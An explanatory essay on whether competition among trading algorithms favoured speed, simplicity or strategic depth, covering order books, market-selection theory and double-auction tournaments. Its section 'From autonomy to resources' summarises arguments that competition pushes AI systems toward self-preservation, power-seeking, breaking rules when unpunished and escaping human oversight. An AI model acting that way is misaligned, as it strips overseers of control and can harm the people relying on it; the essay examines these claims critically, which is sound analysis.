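# Algorithmic trading as a competition among machines: did it reward speed or strategic depth?

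## How automated markets pick winners

Algorithmic trading is the buying and selling of financial assets by computer programs that choose what to trade, when and at what price, without a person approving each order. Firms have run such programs against one another for more than thirty years. They give more capital to programs that earn money and switch off those that lose it, so the markets provide an unusually long record of selection among machines. Some writers on AI safety expect competition to push AI systems towards planning and pursuing goals, and trading is one place to check which kinds of machine survived. The usual answer is that the fast ones did. That may be right, but a fast program can be crude or elaborate, and people may have worked on it for years.

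### The order book

Much of this competition takes place in a limit order book, the exchange's list of standing offers to buy and sell. More than half of the world's financial markets use one, according to *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). The best prices in the small book below come from an example in that survey, but the owners are fictitious.

| Side | Price | Standing orders, earliest first |
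|---|---|---|
| Sell | $1.55 | Dov, 300 shares |
| Sell | $1.54 | Cleo, 200 shares |
| Sell | $1.53 | Ana, 200 shares; then Ben, 100 shares |
| Buy | $1.50 | Eve, 200 shares |
| Buy | $1.49 | Finn, 100 shares |
| Buy | $1.48 | Gus, 200 shares |

The highest buying price, $1.50, is the bid. The lowest selling price, $1.53, is the ask, and the three cents between them are the spread. A newcomer sends an order to buy 400 shares at no more than $1.53. The exchange's software fills the order from the cheapest sellers, in order of arrival, so Ana sells her 200 shares and then Ben sells his 100. Nobody else will sell at $1.53, so the remaining 100 shares stay in the book as a standing order to buy, and the newcomer holds the best bid. The ask is now Cleo's $1.54 and the spread is one cent. If the order had been for only 100 shares, Ana would have sold half of her shares and Ben, who offered the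 same price a moment later, would have sold none.

A buyer willing to pay more still trades at the sellers' standing prices. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) illustrates this with a real snapshot of the order book for Microsoft shares, where the bid was $24.062 and the ask $24.069. An order for 2,000 shares with a limit of $24.08 would buy 1,700 at the sellers' asking prices, and the remaining 300 would become the new bid.

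Under price-time priority, the most common rule, an exchange fills the orders with the best price first and, among orders at the same price, those that arrived earliest. Gould and colleagues describe other rules, such as pro-rata, which is common in futures markets. Under pro-rata, traders offering the same price share an incoming order in proportion to the size of their own orders, so a trader whose order is twice as large as another's gets twice as many shares, whichever of them came first. This gives traders a reason to post larger orders than they want. Which programs do well therefore depends partly on the exchange's rules, and price-time priority favours those that arrive early.

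Suppose Eve's bid and Ana's offer belong to the same firm. If one trader sells to it at $1.50 and another buys from it at $1.53, the firm makes three cents a share. A trader who stands ready both to buy and to sell is a market maker. The spread pays for this service and its risks, which are that the firm may pile up shares it does not want and may trade with people who know more than it does. If news arrives that makes the share worth $1.60, the offer at $1.53 is out of date, and the first buyer to reach it gains seven cents a share at the firm's expense, unless the firm cancels the offer first. A program that keeps many bids and offers in the book may cancel 90% of them or more, often within a second, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), a review of share trading by the US market regulator.

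A firm's latency is the delay between an event and the arrival of the firm's response at the exchange. Cable length, computing time and message queues all add to it. Many firms reduce it through co-location, renting space for their servers beside the exchange's own. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) reports that exchanges check that no tenant's cable is even a few feet shorter than another's. Latency also determines whose orders are at the front of the queue at a given price. In *The War among Algorithms* (2021), an essay in the magazine Berfrois, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie explains that this matters for market-making programs because small incoming orders trade with the front of the queue, while the back tends to trade when a large order uses up all the orders at that price, which is often a sign that the price is about to move.

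### From trading floors to servers

In 1975, when Congress called for a national market system, people on exchange floors did most of the trading in US shares. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange opened Globex, its electronic system for futures, in 1992. High-frequency trading (HFT), automated trading with very short response times, many orders and short holding periods, began in the mid-1990s, according to *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024). The New York Stock Exchange stopped relying on a mainly manual floor in October 2006, after a 2005 regulation ended the special protection of quotes that only a person could fill.

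The SEC reported that between January 2005 and October 2009, the exchange's average time to fill a small order fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7, and its share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79.1% to 25.1%. By then, HFT accounted for half or more of all US share volume by most estimates.

### Profit, loss and redesign

Selection among animals works through births and deaths. In markets it works mainly through capital. The physicist J. Doyne Farmer, in *Market force, ecology, and evolution* (2000), written while he was at the trading firm Prediction Company, describes the process with a simple rule:

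capital next period = capital now + *a* × profit + *γ*

Here *a* is the rate of reinvestment, which can exceed one because good results attract money from outside investors. The term *γ* is money that arrives for reasons other than profit, for instance from a company that trades to reduce its risks. With this inflow, a strategy can lose money year after year and survive, as long as somebody has a use for it.

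A successful strategy also earns less per dollar as more capital follows it, because its own buying pushes the price up and its selling pushes the price down. Its gains grow in proportion to its capital, but the cost of this price impact grows with the square of its capital. If a strategy's yearly profit in millions of dollars is 0.2*c* − 0.001*c*², where *c* is its capital in millions, it earns $10 million with $100 million of capital and nothing with $200 million. The effect is the same whether one firm supplies the capital or ten imitators do, so copying a good strategy can eliminate its profit.

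Returns are very noisy, which makes it hard to tell a good strategy from a lucky one. The usual measure of performance is the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by how much the return varies (Farmer uses a close relative of it). A strategy with a yearly ratio of *S* needs about (2/*S*)² years to show that it is better than luck by two standard deviations, the customary threshold. For a ratio of one, which practitioners consider good, that is four years. Farmer adds that someone who tries twenty random strategies on four years of data may well see one of them pass. Telling two decent strategies apart takes far longer. Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020) calculate in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* that it takes roughly 400 years to confirm an advantage of 0.1 in the ratio.

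By the same arithmetic, a program with a ratio of 10 would prove itself in about two weeks, though only one that trades very often is likely to reach that ratio. Selection can therefore weed out poor high-frequency programs quickly and accurately. A mediocre fund with a long horizon may last a manager's whole career through luck and salesmanship, so survival is weaker evidence of merit for slow strategies.

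Trading firms also adapt as they compete. Their staff study losses, copy what rivals seem to be doing and rewrite the code, so a firm can survive twenty years of competition with none of its original software. Farmer calls financial innovation Lamarckian, after the old theory that animals pass on traits they acquire during life, because the changes are made to meet a need, whereas biological mutations occur regardless of need.

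### What survives, and what it was good at

It therefore matters whether one is counting live rules, firms or kinds of business. A live rule, the decision procedure that runs while the market is open, can spread or disappear. A firm can grow or close while it adopts and drops live rules. One kind of business can also replace another, as happened on the exchanges' floors. Specialists there had privileges of time and place in return for duties to keep trading orderly. The SEC found in 2010 that firms trading for their own account, with neither the privileges nor the duties, had largely taken over the specialists' work.

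A trading firm may have to hire people with rarer skills to run a more rigid trading rule. The programs in the tightest speed races typically run on FPGAs, chips whose circuits an engineer configures for one task. MacKenzie notes that these chips are far less flexible than ordinary computers, and that people who can program them well are scarce and expensive.

A live trading rule is the product of offline research, which includes the design, data analysis and model training done before the rule is put to use. Prediction Company's computers, for example, made every trading decision without human intervention, but their programs had been developed through a long process of trial and error on past data. This research can take years, even if the live rule has only a few millionths of a second to respond. A program that does no planning while it trades may therefore still reflect a great deal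 of earlier planning by others.

Discussions of trading machines often conflate four properties. Speed is how soon a system acts after new information reaches it, compared with its rivals. Simplicity is how few inputs and steps its trading rule needs. Strategic depth is how much its decisions depend on a model of the market and the other participants, on planning over several steps, or on a long horizon. Adaptation is a change of behaviour in response to experience, whether the software or its designers make the change.

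Trading programs can combine speed, planning and learning in most ways. A market-making program that keeps re-estimating how often better-informed traders hit its quotes is fast and adaptive. The trend follower in the model of Scholl and colleagues is slow and simple, since it works at a daily pace and uses two past prices. A program that spreads the sale of a large holding over a week may plan carefully but never learn.

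*Fools Rush In* (2019) describes simulations in which trading programs competed against each other, with each program's reaction time taken into account. Once reaction time counted, AA, an adaptive strategy that researchers had long considered the best in the field, lost to a simple non-adaptive one called SHVR. However, being faster did not always help, because the result depended on which strategies were in the market. SHVR's victory also came in static markets, where conditions stay the same and an adaptive program has little to adapt to.

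### Four possible outcomes

Competition may have made the winners faster and simpler. If so, the trading rules in use would have come to rely on fewer inputs and look less far ahead, profit would have gone to the firms with the lowest latency, and firms would have spent on cables and chips while their research stagnated or shrank. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe the algorithms in current human-machine systems, including trading, as relatively simple. That is not enough to establish that competition favored simplicity, because a short program can be the product of long research.

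The winners may instead have become deeper and more adaptive, in which case capital would have moved to systems that model their rivals, plan over many steps and learn as they go. The cleanest test is a market that removes the advantage of speed. If deeper strategies gain ground there, speed had been masking the value of depth. According to Farmer, a trader can pursue every pattern at once when modelling takes few resources, but traders specialise when it takes many. He also suspects that strategies may have to grow more complicated just to keep up with one another, so added depth may not bring added profit.

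Trading firms may also have kept their live rules quick while their offline research grew deeper. If so, their response times would have held steady or fallen even as the same firms added researchers, data and computing power. The orders arriving at an exchange would look the same if strategies had simply become less complex, so telling the two apart requires other evidence, such as budgets, payrolls and interviews.

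The remaining possibility is that different strategies coexist, and theory is most useful here. Scholl and colleagues simulated a market with value investors, trend followers and "noise traders", who buy and sell largely at random. The three groups earned equal returns when noise traders held about 43% of the wealth, a larger share than either of the other groups. Each strategy's return fell as its share of the wealth grew.

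Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, gets a similar result from two types, disciplined traders and traders who rely on rules of thumb. Disciplined traders profit from the others' mistakes. In return, they supply offers to trade and steadier prices, which make trading by rule of thumb cheaper. Let *b* and *d* measure these two benefits, and let *θ* be the advantage, after costs, that disciplined traders have when they are rare. If *θ* lies between zero and *b* + *d*, the disciplined share settles at *θ*/(*b* + *d*). With Zhang's illustrative numbers (*b* = 1, *d* = 0.6, *θ* = 0.6), that is 37.5%. In this example, disciplined trading costs 0.4 more than trading by rule of thumb at first, and it would have to cost 0.6 less than trading by rule of thumb before the other type died out. Automation that only lowers the cost of discipline changes the shares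 of the two types but eliminates neither. If the two types mainly harm each other, though, one of them takes over, and which one depends on the starting mixture.

Neither model is based on data about who actually trades, and Zhang's result follows largely from the assumption that the two types of trader help each other. But the models do provide a test of coexistence, which is whether a type of trader starts to earn more when it becomes rare. Finding both types in the market for ten years would prove little, because selection is slow enough that one of them may still be disappearing.

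## Why competition might reward planning, or remove it

The coexistence models start with fixed types of trader. An older argument in economics holds that competition favours traders who reason well, and several writers on AI safety expect it to favour machines that act on their own, pursue goals and gather resources. If these views are right, thirty years of automated trading should have produced programs with more strategic depth. But reasoning takes time and data, so a simple rule may outperform a more sophisticated one.

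### Survival of the better forecaster

The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that markets select firms by the profits they actually make, regardless of how they make them. A firm only has to do better than its rivals. Alchian wrote that "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf" (quoted in Blume and Easley's *Market Competition and Selection*, 2007). Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that businesses that act as if they were rationally maximising profit will expand and the rest will shrink, so economists can assume maximisation even if no manager calculates it. Paul Cootner made a similar argument about investors in 1964, claiming that a group that forecast better than average would grow richer and have more influence on prices, which would then move closer to true values.

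Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, worked out when this holds. Their result applies to complete markets, in which traders can bet separately on every possible outcome. Each trader has beliefs about the odds and a discount factor, the weight the trader gives to consumption next period compared with consumption now. A patient trader has a discount factor close to one and saves more. For events that repeat independently with fixed odds, the traders who survive are those with the highest value of

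survival index = ln(discount factor) − Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

where *p* is the true probability of an outcome, *q* is the probability the trader gives it, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Statisticians call the sum relative entropy. It is zero when the beliefs are exactly right and grows as they move away from the truth. Anyone whose index is below the highest ends up with a vanishing share of consumption. As long as the economy's total output stays within bounds, the traders' attitudes to risk make no difference.

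Trader A knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, while trader B believes it is fair. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) analyses a market in which traders reinvest a fraction of their wealth equal to the discount factor and split it between heads tickets and tails tickets according to their beliefs about the coin. Suppose each has $100 to invest. A puts $60 on heads and $40 on tails, and B puts $50 on each. Heads has attracted $110 of the $200, so a ticket that pays $1 on heads costs 55 cents. If the coin lands heads, A collects $109 and B $91. If it lands tails, A collects $89 and B $111.

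Heads comes up more often, so A tends to pull ahead. With equal patience, the logarithm of B's wealth relative to A's falls by an average of 0.020 per toss, which is B's relative entropy. After 100 tosses with the expected 60 heads, B has about 13% as much as A. But luck can still leave B ahead after 100 tosses, which happens about 18% of the time, when no more than 55 land heads.

Patience can outweigh accuracy:

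| Trader | Believed chance of heads | Discount factor | ln(discount factor) | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, patient | 0.6 | 0.99 | −0.0101 | 0 | −0.0101 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.99 | −0.0101 | 0.0201 | −0.0302 |
| A, impatient | 0.6 | 0.96 | −0.0408 | 0 | −0.0408 |

A is impatient and consumes 4% of its wealth each round, while B consumes 1%. A loses more from the extra consumption than B loses from its mistake. After 100 typical tosses, B has nearly three times A's wealth. In the long run, B owns almost everything and a heads ticket is wrongly priced at 50 cents.

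Even among equally patient traders, selection can make prices less accurate. Replace A with C, who believes that heads has a 70% chance. While B and C are equally rich, their errors cancel and heads costs exactly 60 cents. But C's relative entropy is 0.023, slightly more than B's, so B gradually gains nearly all the wealth and the price drifts to 50 cents. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that a market which selects the most accurate trader loses any gain from balancing opposite errors.

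None of this requires a trader to plan. The long horizon that the index rewards is just a high rate of saving. A program with two fixed instructions, to reinvest 99% of its money and to put 60% of that on heads, does exactly as well as the patient A. It has no model of B, and it would do no worse if its programmer had guessed the 60%.

Pursuing a sensible goal can even bankrupt a firm. Dutta and Radner (1999), whose work Blume and Easley summarise, studied firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends, discounting later ones. Such a firm pays out so much that a run of losses will almost surely bankrupt it eventually, though other policies would give it some chance of surviving for ever.

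### Missing markets and free thinking

The theorem can fail when markets are incomplete. Blume and Easley construct an example in which an asset doubles each saver's money. One trader knows this, while another believes that it triples. The optimist saves more because of this mistake, and the market offers no asset that would let the informed trader bet against it. The informed trader's share of their combined wealth falls from half to about 2.5% in nine periods. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but it shows that a trader with correct beliefs can still end up with a smaller share of wealth when the market offers no way to bet on them. Real exchanges offer bets on only a small part of what can happen.

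For trading machines, the more important gap is that computation in the coin market is free and instantaneous. A and B buy at the same price at the same moment, whether their programs ran for a microsecond or a month.

In a model by Sciubba (2005), which Blume and Easley describe, informed traders do pay for their information, and uninformed traders still survive. In *Market Selection and Asymmetric Information* (Mailath and Sandroni, 2000), traders gather information by different methods. Better information helps a trader survive under some conditions, but the amount of noise in the economy also matters. If prices already reveal everything the informed traders know, their knowledge gives them no advantage. These models suggest that the best-informed traders don't always win, but they still don't include a queue in which a slow trader loses its place.

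### From autonomy to resources

The AI-safety argument starts with the delay that the economists left out. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the essayist Gwern, compares tool AIs, which give people answers, with agent AIs, which act on their own, and uses high-frequency trading as one example. If a person's approval takes up half of the time needed for each decision, no improvement to the program can more than double the overall speed, and a rival that doesn't need approval has no such limit. The half is hypothetical and far too low. If a person needs a quarter of a second and the program needs 10 microseconds, the person accounts for more than 99.99% of the delay.

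Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose to companies that hand control to AI. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes how a firm could give up that oversight. People check an AI's work carefully at first, but after months without a correction, the firm drops the checks to save money. Trading strongly supports this first premise, that firms will give up oversight, because trading firms have long let programs place orders without human approval.

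The second premise is that competition then favours systems that pursue goals. Gwern argues that an agent can do whatever a tool can, by choosing not to act, and can do better wherever acting helps. Acting also helps it learn, because it can choose which data to collect. A trading program that places small orders to see how the price responds will learn things it could not learn by watching alone.

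An agent pays for every experiment it runs. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is useless, and a long enough horizon for exploration to be worthwhile. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that narrow tools would win economically despite the benefits of agency.

At least in trading, a program can act autonomously without being given an open-ended goal. Removing the person made it faster, so it can send thousands of orders a minute without approval, but its only choices may be to buy, sell or cancel, within limits that its engineers have set.

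The third premise is that the winners will gather resources. Hendrycks starts from three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems can meet all three. Hendrycks expects self-preservation and power-seeking to be among the traits that spread. A company is more likely to keep a system that is entangled in its daily work than one that is easy to switch off. A system that will break a rule when it can escape punishment has more options than one that never breaks rules.

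In trading, however, a program can gain resources without seeking them. If it makes money, its owners give it more capital, even if it is only a ten-line rule. A growing account is therefore no evidence of a drive to acquire resources. Better evidence would be programs that do well because they secure more capital, data or protection from shutdown than their trading profits earn them.

Andrew Critch, a former algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street, puts less weight on any single system's goals. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagines companies that automate their management, trade with one another ever faster and eventually use up resources that people need to live. Software replaces the managers first in one version and the engineers first in another, but the outcome is the same. Critch describes competitive pressure as a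 control loop that keeps removing whatever is slow, including people. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to lose influence, even if AI systems never coordinate to seize power. Both arguments could therefore hold even if competition is found to favour simple machines, but Hendrycks's claims about power-seeking and deception would lose some support.

These writers rely on trading to different degrees. Gwern uses it to illustrate the disadvantage of human delay, and mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, whose staff could not easily find and stop a fault before the losses mounted. Hendrycks names securities trading once as a job that companies already give to AI, but draws the historical examples from chess programs and web browsers. Kulveit and colleagues list trading, product recommendation and logistics as areas where people have already delegated some small choices. In Critch's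 post, the stock market is part of a fictional story. None of these passages compares the trading programs that won with those that lost.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats trading as a precedent. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, leading US share indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, with almost $1 trillion in market value erased at one point. Because the collapse took minutes after a move to automated trading that had taken years, it is decent evidence that gradual delegation can end in sudden failure. It is not evidence about whether the programs involved had gained any strategic depth. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises the separate problem that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

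### The case for crude rules

Suppose two programs are competing to buy the same shares after news that may have made a quote out of date. Buying at that price earns seven cents a share if the news is real and loses three if it is not. A simple program is right 70% of the time, so it would make an average of four cents a share. A more careful one is right 90% of the time and would average six, but it takes ten times as long to decide. By the time it has finished, the simple program has bought the shares, and the careful one makes nothing.

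According to *Fools Rush In*, most research on trading programs focused on how they set prices and ignored how long they took to do so. *Methods Matter* (2020) re-examined well-known trading algorithms published between 1993 and 2008, partly in a simulator where traders run in parallel without waiting for one another. A trading agent with no intelligence routinely beat the AI-based ones.

The careful program's designers could avoid the delay by working out the best response to each kind of announcement in advance and storing the responses in a table. Looking up a response may take no longer than applying the simple rule, so a race to arrive first may make research done beforehand more valuable.

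Simple rules also have an advantage when data are scarce and noisy. Suppose an analyst estimates the average monthly returns of ten shares from 25 months of data. The true averages are 0.8% for five of the shares and 1.2% for the other five, but a share's return in a given month typically differs from its average by five percentage points. A complex rule estimates each share's average separately. These estimates have no bias, meaning that their errors would average out over many repetitions, but they have a high variance. Each estimate typically misses by one percentage point, for an average squared error of 1.

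A simple rule predicts the same return for all ten shares, their overall average. It is biased, because even with unlimited data it would be wrong about every share by 0.2 points, which adds 0.04 to the squared error. But it pools 250 observations instead of 25, so if the shares move independently, noise adds only 0.1. The total is 0.14, about a seventh of the complex rule's error. The complex rule has overfitted, treating noise as differences between the shares. It would need about 47 years of data to match the simple rule, and by then the companies might be quite different.

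Blume and Easley find the same penalty in the market selection theorem. Suppose two equally patient traders update their beliefs using Bayes' rule, and both would eventually discover the truth. The one who has to estimate more parameters learns more slowly, and the market drives that trader out. Blume and Easley's formula implies that each unnecessary parameter roughly halves a trader's wealth, relative to that of a rival without it, every time the number of observations quadruples.

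More data makes a complex rule less likely to overfit. A pattern that recurs every minute would supply as many observations in two trading days as the monthly returns do in 47 years, if it lasts that long, and a firm that cleans its data better than its rivals can adopt a complex rule sooner. Overfitting is therefore mainly a reason to expect simple rules among slow strategies, while the race to arrive first is a reason to expect them among fast ones. Gwern's claim that an agent can always match a tool depends on having enough data. Hendrycks lists simplicity, along with accuracy and efficiency, among the properties that affect how widely an AI spreads.

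Planning can also make a trader predictable. Suppose a fund sells 100,000 shares in ten equal batches, one every half hour, and each batch lowers the price by two cents. A rival that recognises the pattern after three batches can sell some of its own shares at once and buy them back after the tenth, when the last seven batches have lowered the price by 14 cents. The rival's selling also reduces what the fund gets for its remaining shares. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) reports evidence of such anticipation in real markets, where the trades of some high-frequency algorithms consistently predict the orders that human traders will send later.

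The fund could respond by varying the size and timing of its batches at random, which is easy. It could also model what its rivals can detect, but that is harder. The rival needed at least a rough model of the fund, so predation may reward strategic depth in one trader even though it punishes it in another. Some programs need very little strategic depth. Kaplan's, for example, won the Santa Fe trading tournament by waiting while others bargained.

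Each trader's best move depends on what the others do, and all of them keep changing their strategies. *Exploring Coevolutionary Dynamics of Competitive Arms-Races* (2021) examines whether traders who adapt to one another can settle on a stable set of behaviours that is worse than others they could have reached. If they can, even a strategy that has survived every challenge may be good only against the rivals it has faced.

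## The Santa Fe tournament and its re-runs

In March 1990 the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, began a series of tournaments in which computer programs traded with one another. According to the institute's notes for entrants, the idea had come up two years earlier at a meeting of its economics programme. The organisers, John Miller, Richard Palmer and John Rust, drew inspiration from Robert Axelrod's tournament of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. They wanted to find out, among other things, whether complex trading strategies would beat simple ones.

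Rust, Miller and Palmer (1994), in *Characterizing effective trading strategies*, compared 30 trading programs and found that one rule of thumb significantly outperformed more elaborate entries, including programs that predicted prices statistically and programs that learned.

### Thirty programs and a token market

The programs traded imaginary tokens under the rules in the organisers' guide, the Santa Fe Institute's *Double Auction Tournament* (1989). Before each round, the software assigned every buyer a value for each token and every seller a cost. A buyer that paid 175 for a token worth 250 made a profit of 75. These figures were private, but they stayed the same for several trading periods, so a program could use what it observed in one period to trade in the next.

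Trading alternated between bid-offer steps and buy-sell steps. In a bid-offer step, any buyer could bid and any seller could make an offer, as long as it improved on the best bid or offer so far. In a buy-sell step, only the buyer with the best bid could accept the best offer, and only the seller with the best offer could accept the best bid. If both asked to trade, the software picked one request at random. After each trade, the bargaining started over.

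The organisers divided time into steps to cancel out delays in processors and networks, so a program that answered in a millisecond had no advantage over one that took longer, provided both answered in time. This makes the tournament a good test of whether simple rules win for reasons other than speed.

The organisers invited students, economists, computer scientists and professional traders to compete for shares of $10,000 in proportion to their trading profits. Niu and Parsons (2009) report in *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* that most entries were simple rules based on the entrants' intuition about markets.

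Todd Kaplan's program won. It let the others bargain and then, once the best bid and offer were close, it would "jump in and steal the deal". In a worked example from the organisers' guide, with three buyers and three sellers, the best bid and offer start one bout of bargaining at 80 and 250 and reach 180 and 200 two steps later. A fourth buyer with a token worth 260 to it, following a rule like Kaplan's that treats a gap of 20 as close enough, would step in at that point.

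1. While the best prices are 80 and 250, and then 125 and 225, it makes no bid.
2. At 180 and 200 the gap is small enough. If nobody trades first, it bids 200 in the next bid-offer step. Unless another buyer goes higher, it now holds the best bid, and with it the right to buy.
3. It accepts the standing offer of 200 and makes a profit of 60.

The program waited while the other buyers brought the price down. Niu and Parsons attribute its success to this patience, which let it exploit both clever and stupid rivals.

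In their guide, the organisers mentioned the option to "hang behind" the leaders and jump in when a trade seemed imminent. They thought this would require good knowledge of how the other traders were likely to behave, but Kaplan's program did it with very little strategic depth.

Still, the result is weaker evidence for simplicity than it looks. The runner-up worked in much the same way, so the top two places went to a single idea. Chen and Tai note in *A Comparison of Effective Trading Agents in Double Auction Markets* that the winner did not predict, optimise, adapt or use random numbers, but that some other programs with the same properties did badly. The $10,000 in prize money averaged $333 for each of the 30 entries, which gave entrants little reason to spend months on research. A well-funded learning program might have done better than the ones people submitted.

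### When everybody waits

Economists judge such a market by its efficiency, the total profit of all traders as a percentage of the most they could have made together. Miller, Palmer and Rust (1992) report allocations that were nearly 100% efficient. Niu and Parsons report about 97% efficiency in experiments that left out the last-placed programs, and somewhat less in those that included them.

Rust and his colleagues also ran an evolutionary version, in which the more profitable programs became more numerous. Kaplan's program did best while the different types were about equally common, so its share grew. But once it was in the majority, the market became much less efficient, and the population went through a cycle instead of settling on the tournament's winner.

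The likely reason is that Kaplan's program relies on other traders to name a price. If most traders are waiting for the gap to close, few are left to close it, and trades that would have benefited both sides never happen. This fits the coexistence test from Scholl and colleagues' market models, since waiting is profitable when few others do it. A tournament with one copy of each entry could not have shown what happens when most traders wait.

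Kaplan's program also did less well once its rivals improved. The strongest rival came from the economist Steven Gjerstad, and researchers call it GD, after Gjerstad and a co-author, John Dickhaut. GD uses a crude model of the other traders. From recent bids, offers and trades, it estimates the chance that another trader will accept each possible price. If a token is worth 100 to a GD buyer, and it estimates that bids of 80, 90 and 95 have a 20%, 60% and 80% chance of success, the expected profits are 4, 6 and 4, so it bids 90.

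Niu and Parsons describe two tests in which Gerald Tesauro and Rajarshi Das at IBM ran GD against Kaplan's program. In the first test, a single trader of one type entered a market full of the other. In the second, each type had half the buyers and half the sellers, with matching values. GD beat Kaplan's program in both, and so did ZIP, a simpler program that adjusts its profit margin as it trades. The results held when the researchers varied the market's rules.

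William Walsh and colleagues later calculated how a population of traders would evolve if they could switch between GD, ZIP and Kaplan's program. The population could settle into more than one stable state, depending on the starting mixture. When the researchers made GD slightly more profitable and the other two slightly less, GD took over from most starting points. A small improvement in one program can therefore change which kind of program selection favours, so it is risky to generalise from any one contest.

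### Random traders and human ones

Another result from these years made trading look even easier. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder let programs bid at random and measured the efficiency of the resulting markets. One kind of program picked any price at all. The other, known as ZIC (for "zero intelligence, constrained"), also picked at random but never chose a price at which it would lose money.

| Traders | Efficiency in five markets |
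|---|---|
| Random, losses possible | 48.8% to 90.0% |
| Random, no losses (ZIC) | 97.1% to 99.9% |
| People | 90.2% to 100.0% |

In three of the five markets, ZIC programs were slightly more efficient than people. The programs' efficiency comes mostly from the auction's rules. Niu and Parsons explain that buyers with high values tend to make higher random bids, and sellers with low costs tend to make lower random offers, so these traders usually trade with each other first.

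High market efficiency doesn't make ZIC a good strategy, because efficiency measures the traders' total profit, not how it is divided. In a market of only ZIC traders, no trader exploits the random bids. ZIC usually does poorly against other programs. Intelligence may add little to the total profit but still determine how traders share it.

Dave Cliff, then working with Hewlett-Packard, also showed that ZIC traders' prices approach the equilibrium price, at which supply equals demand, only if the supply and demand curves are about equally steep. Cliff designed ZIP, short for "zero intelligence plus", to fix this. A ZIP buyer raises its profit margin when a trade occurs below its own bid, which suggests it is offering too much, and lowers the margin when others outbid it.

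In 2001 an IBM team put two trading programs, ZIP and a modified GD, into markets with human traders. According to Niu and Parsons, the programs made about 20% more profit than the people in every experiment. Newspapers around the world reported the result.

*Fools Rush In* explains that IBM made the programs sleep between actions, for about one second in the fast version and five in the slow one. This put their reaction times within a human range, so they did not win through inhuman speed. The IBM researchers suspected that human error was part of the reason the programs won, and they noticed that people improved as they got used to the software. The experiment therefore shows that fairly simple adaptive programs could price better than novices at roughly human speed. It is less clear how they would have done against experienced professionals.

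### The long reign of AA

For the next decade or so, researchers tried to build a program that would beat the others. The main contenders appear below, with how each sets its bid as a buyer. *Fools Rush In* measured the computing times of the first five over 52 million calls to their code. An earlier study had found that GDX, IBM's successor to GD, took about ten times as long as AA.

| Program | How it sets a bid | Computing time (millionths of a second) |
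|---|---|---|
| Giveaway (GVWY) | Bids its limit, the most it is allowed to pay | 4.2 |
| Shaver (SHVR) | Bids one tick more than the best bid, up to its limit | 6.9 |
| ZIC | Picks a random price up to its limit | 7.1 |
| ZIP | Bids its limit minus a profit margin that it keeps adjusting | 8.4 |
| Adaptive-Aggressive (AA) | Does the same, but also estimates the equilibrium price | 9.5 |
| GDX | Estimates each bid's chance of success and plans for long-term profit | Roughly ten times AA's |

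Perukrishnen Vytelingum introduced AA in 2006. It averages past trades to estimate the equilibrium price and compares this with its own limit. A buyer whose limit is below the estimate will struggle to trade, so AA bids closer to the limit. If the limit is well above the estimate, AA can hold out for a lower price.

By 2008, researchers generally agreed that AA beat GDX, GDX beat ZIP, and ZIP beat ZIC. The top three all learn from the market and two of them build some model of it, so the ranking seems to reward adaptation and, partly, depth. It doesn't match depth exactly, because GDX plans furthest ahead and still lost to AA. The ranking also came from a few thousand test sessions in a small number of market set-ups.

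In a 2015 master's thesis, D. Vach varied how many traders used AA, GDX and ZIP. AA performed best only when many of the other traders also used it, and GDX did better across large parts of the range of mixtures. Cliff followed up with more than 3.4 million simulated sessions and found mixtures in which ZIP and even the Shaver outperformed AA. When the equilibrium price moved continuously, following real price data, a modified version of AA earned significantly less than either ZIP or the Shaver.

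The Shaver was originally added to Cliff's simulator as something of a joke about high-frequency trading, according to *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021). It has no memory and does not learn, and its whole strategy fits in a line or two of code. Like Kaplan's program, it relies on other traders to find a sensible price. Together, Vach's and Cliff's results suggest that AA's long run as the top strategy owed a good deal to the opponents and markets that researchers happened to choose.

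### Learning with a thousand days to spare

The programs had little time to learn in any of these contests, but Chen and Tai gave theirs much longer. They used a market like the Santa Fe one, with four buyers and four sellers, and kept its discrete steps so that fast calculation would bring no advantage. In their first experiment, they ran 1,000 random line-ups for 1,000 trading days each. GD earned the most on average. Adaptive programs generally earned more than fixed rules of thumb, though their profits also varied more.

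Chen and Tai then added a learner that used genetic programming, a method of breeding computer programs. The learner kept a pool of trading rules, picked one at random each day, and periodically bred new rules from the more profitable ones. They tried pools of 5, 20 and 50 rules over 7,000 days. With 5 or 50 rules, the learner eventually beat every other program, including GD. With 20, it nearly matched GD but on average did not beat it.

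The learner took hundreds of trading days to perform well, and in some cases more than a thousand, which is about four years on a real exchange. Its rivals kept the same basic designs throughout, whereas real firms would have had time to respond. But much of this learning could happen in simulation before a program trades, which would use computing time without losing the owner money.

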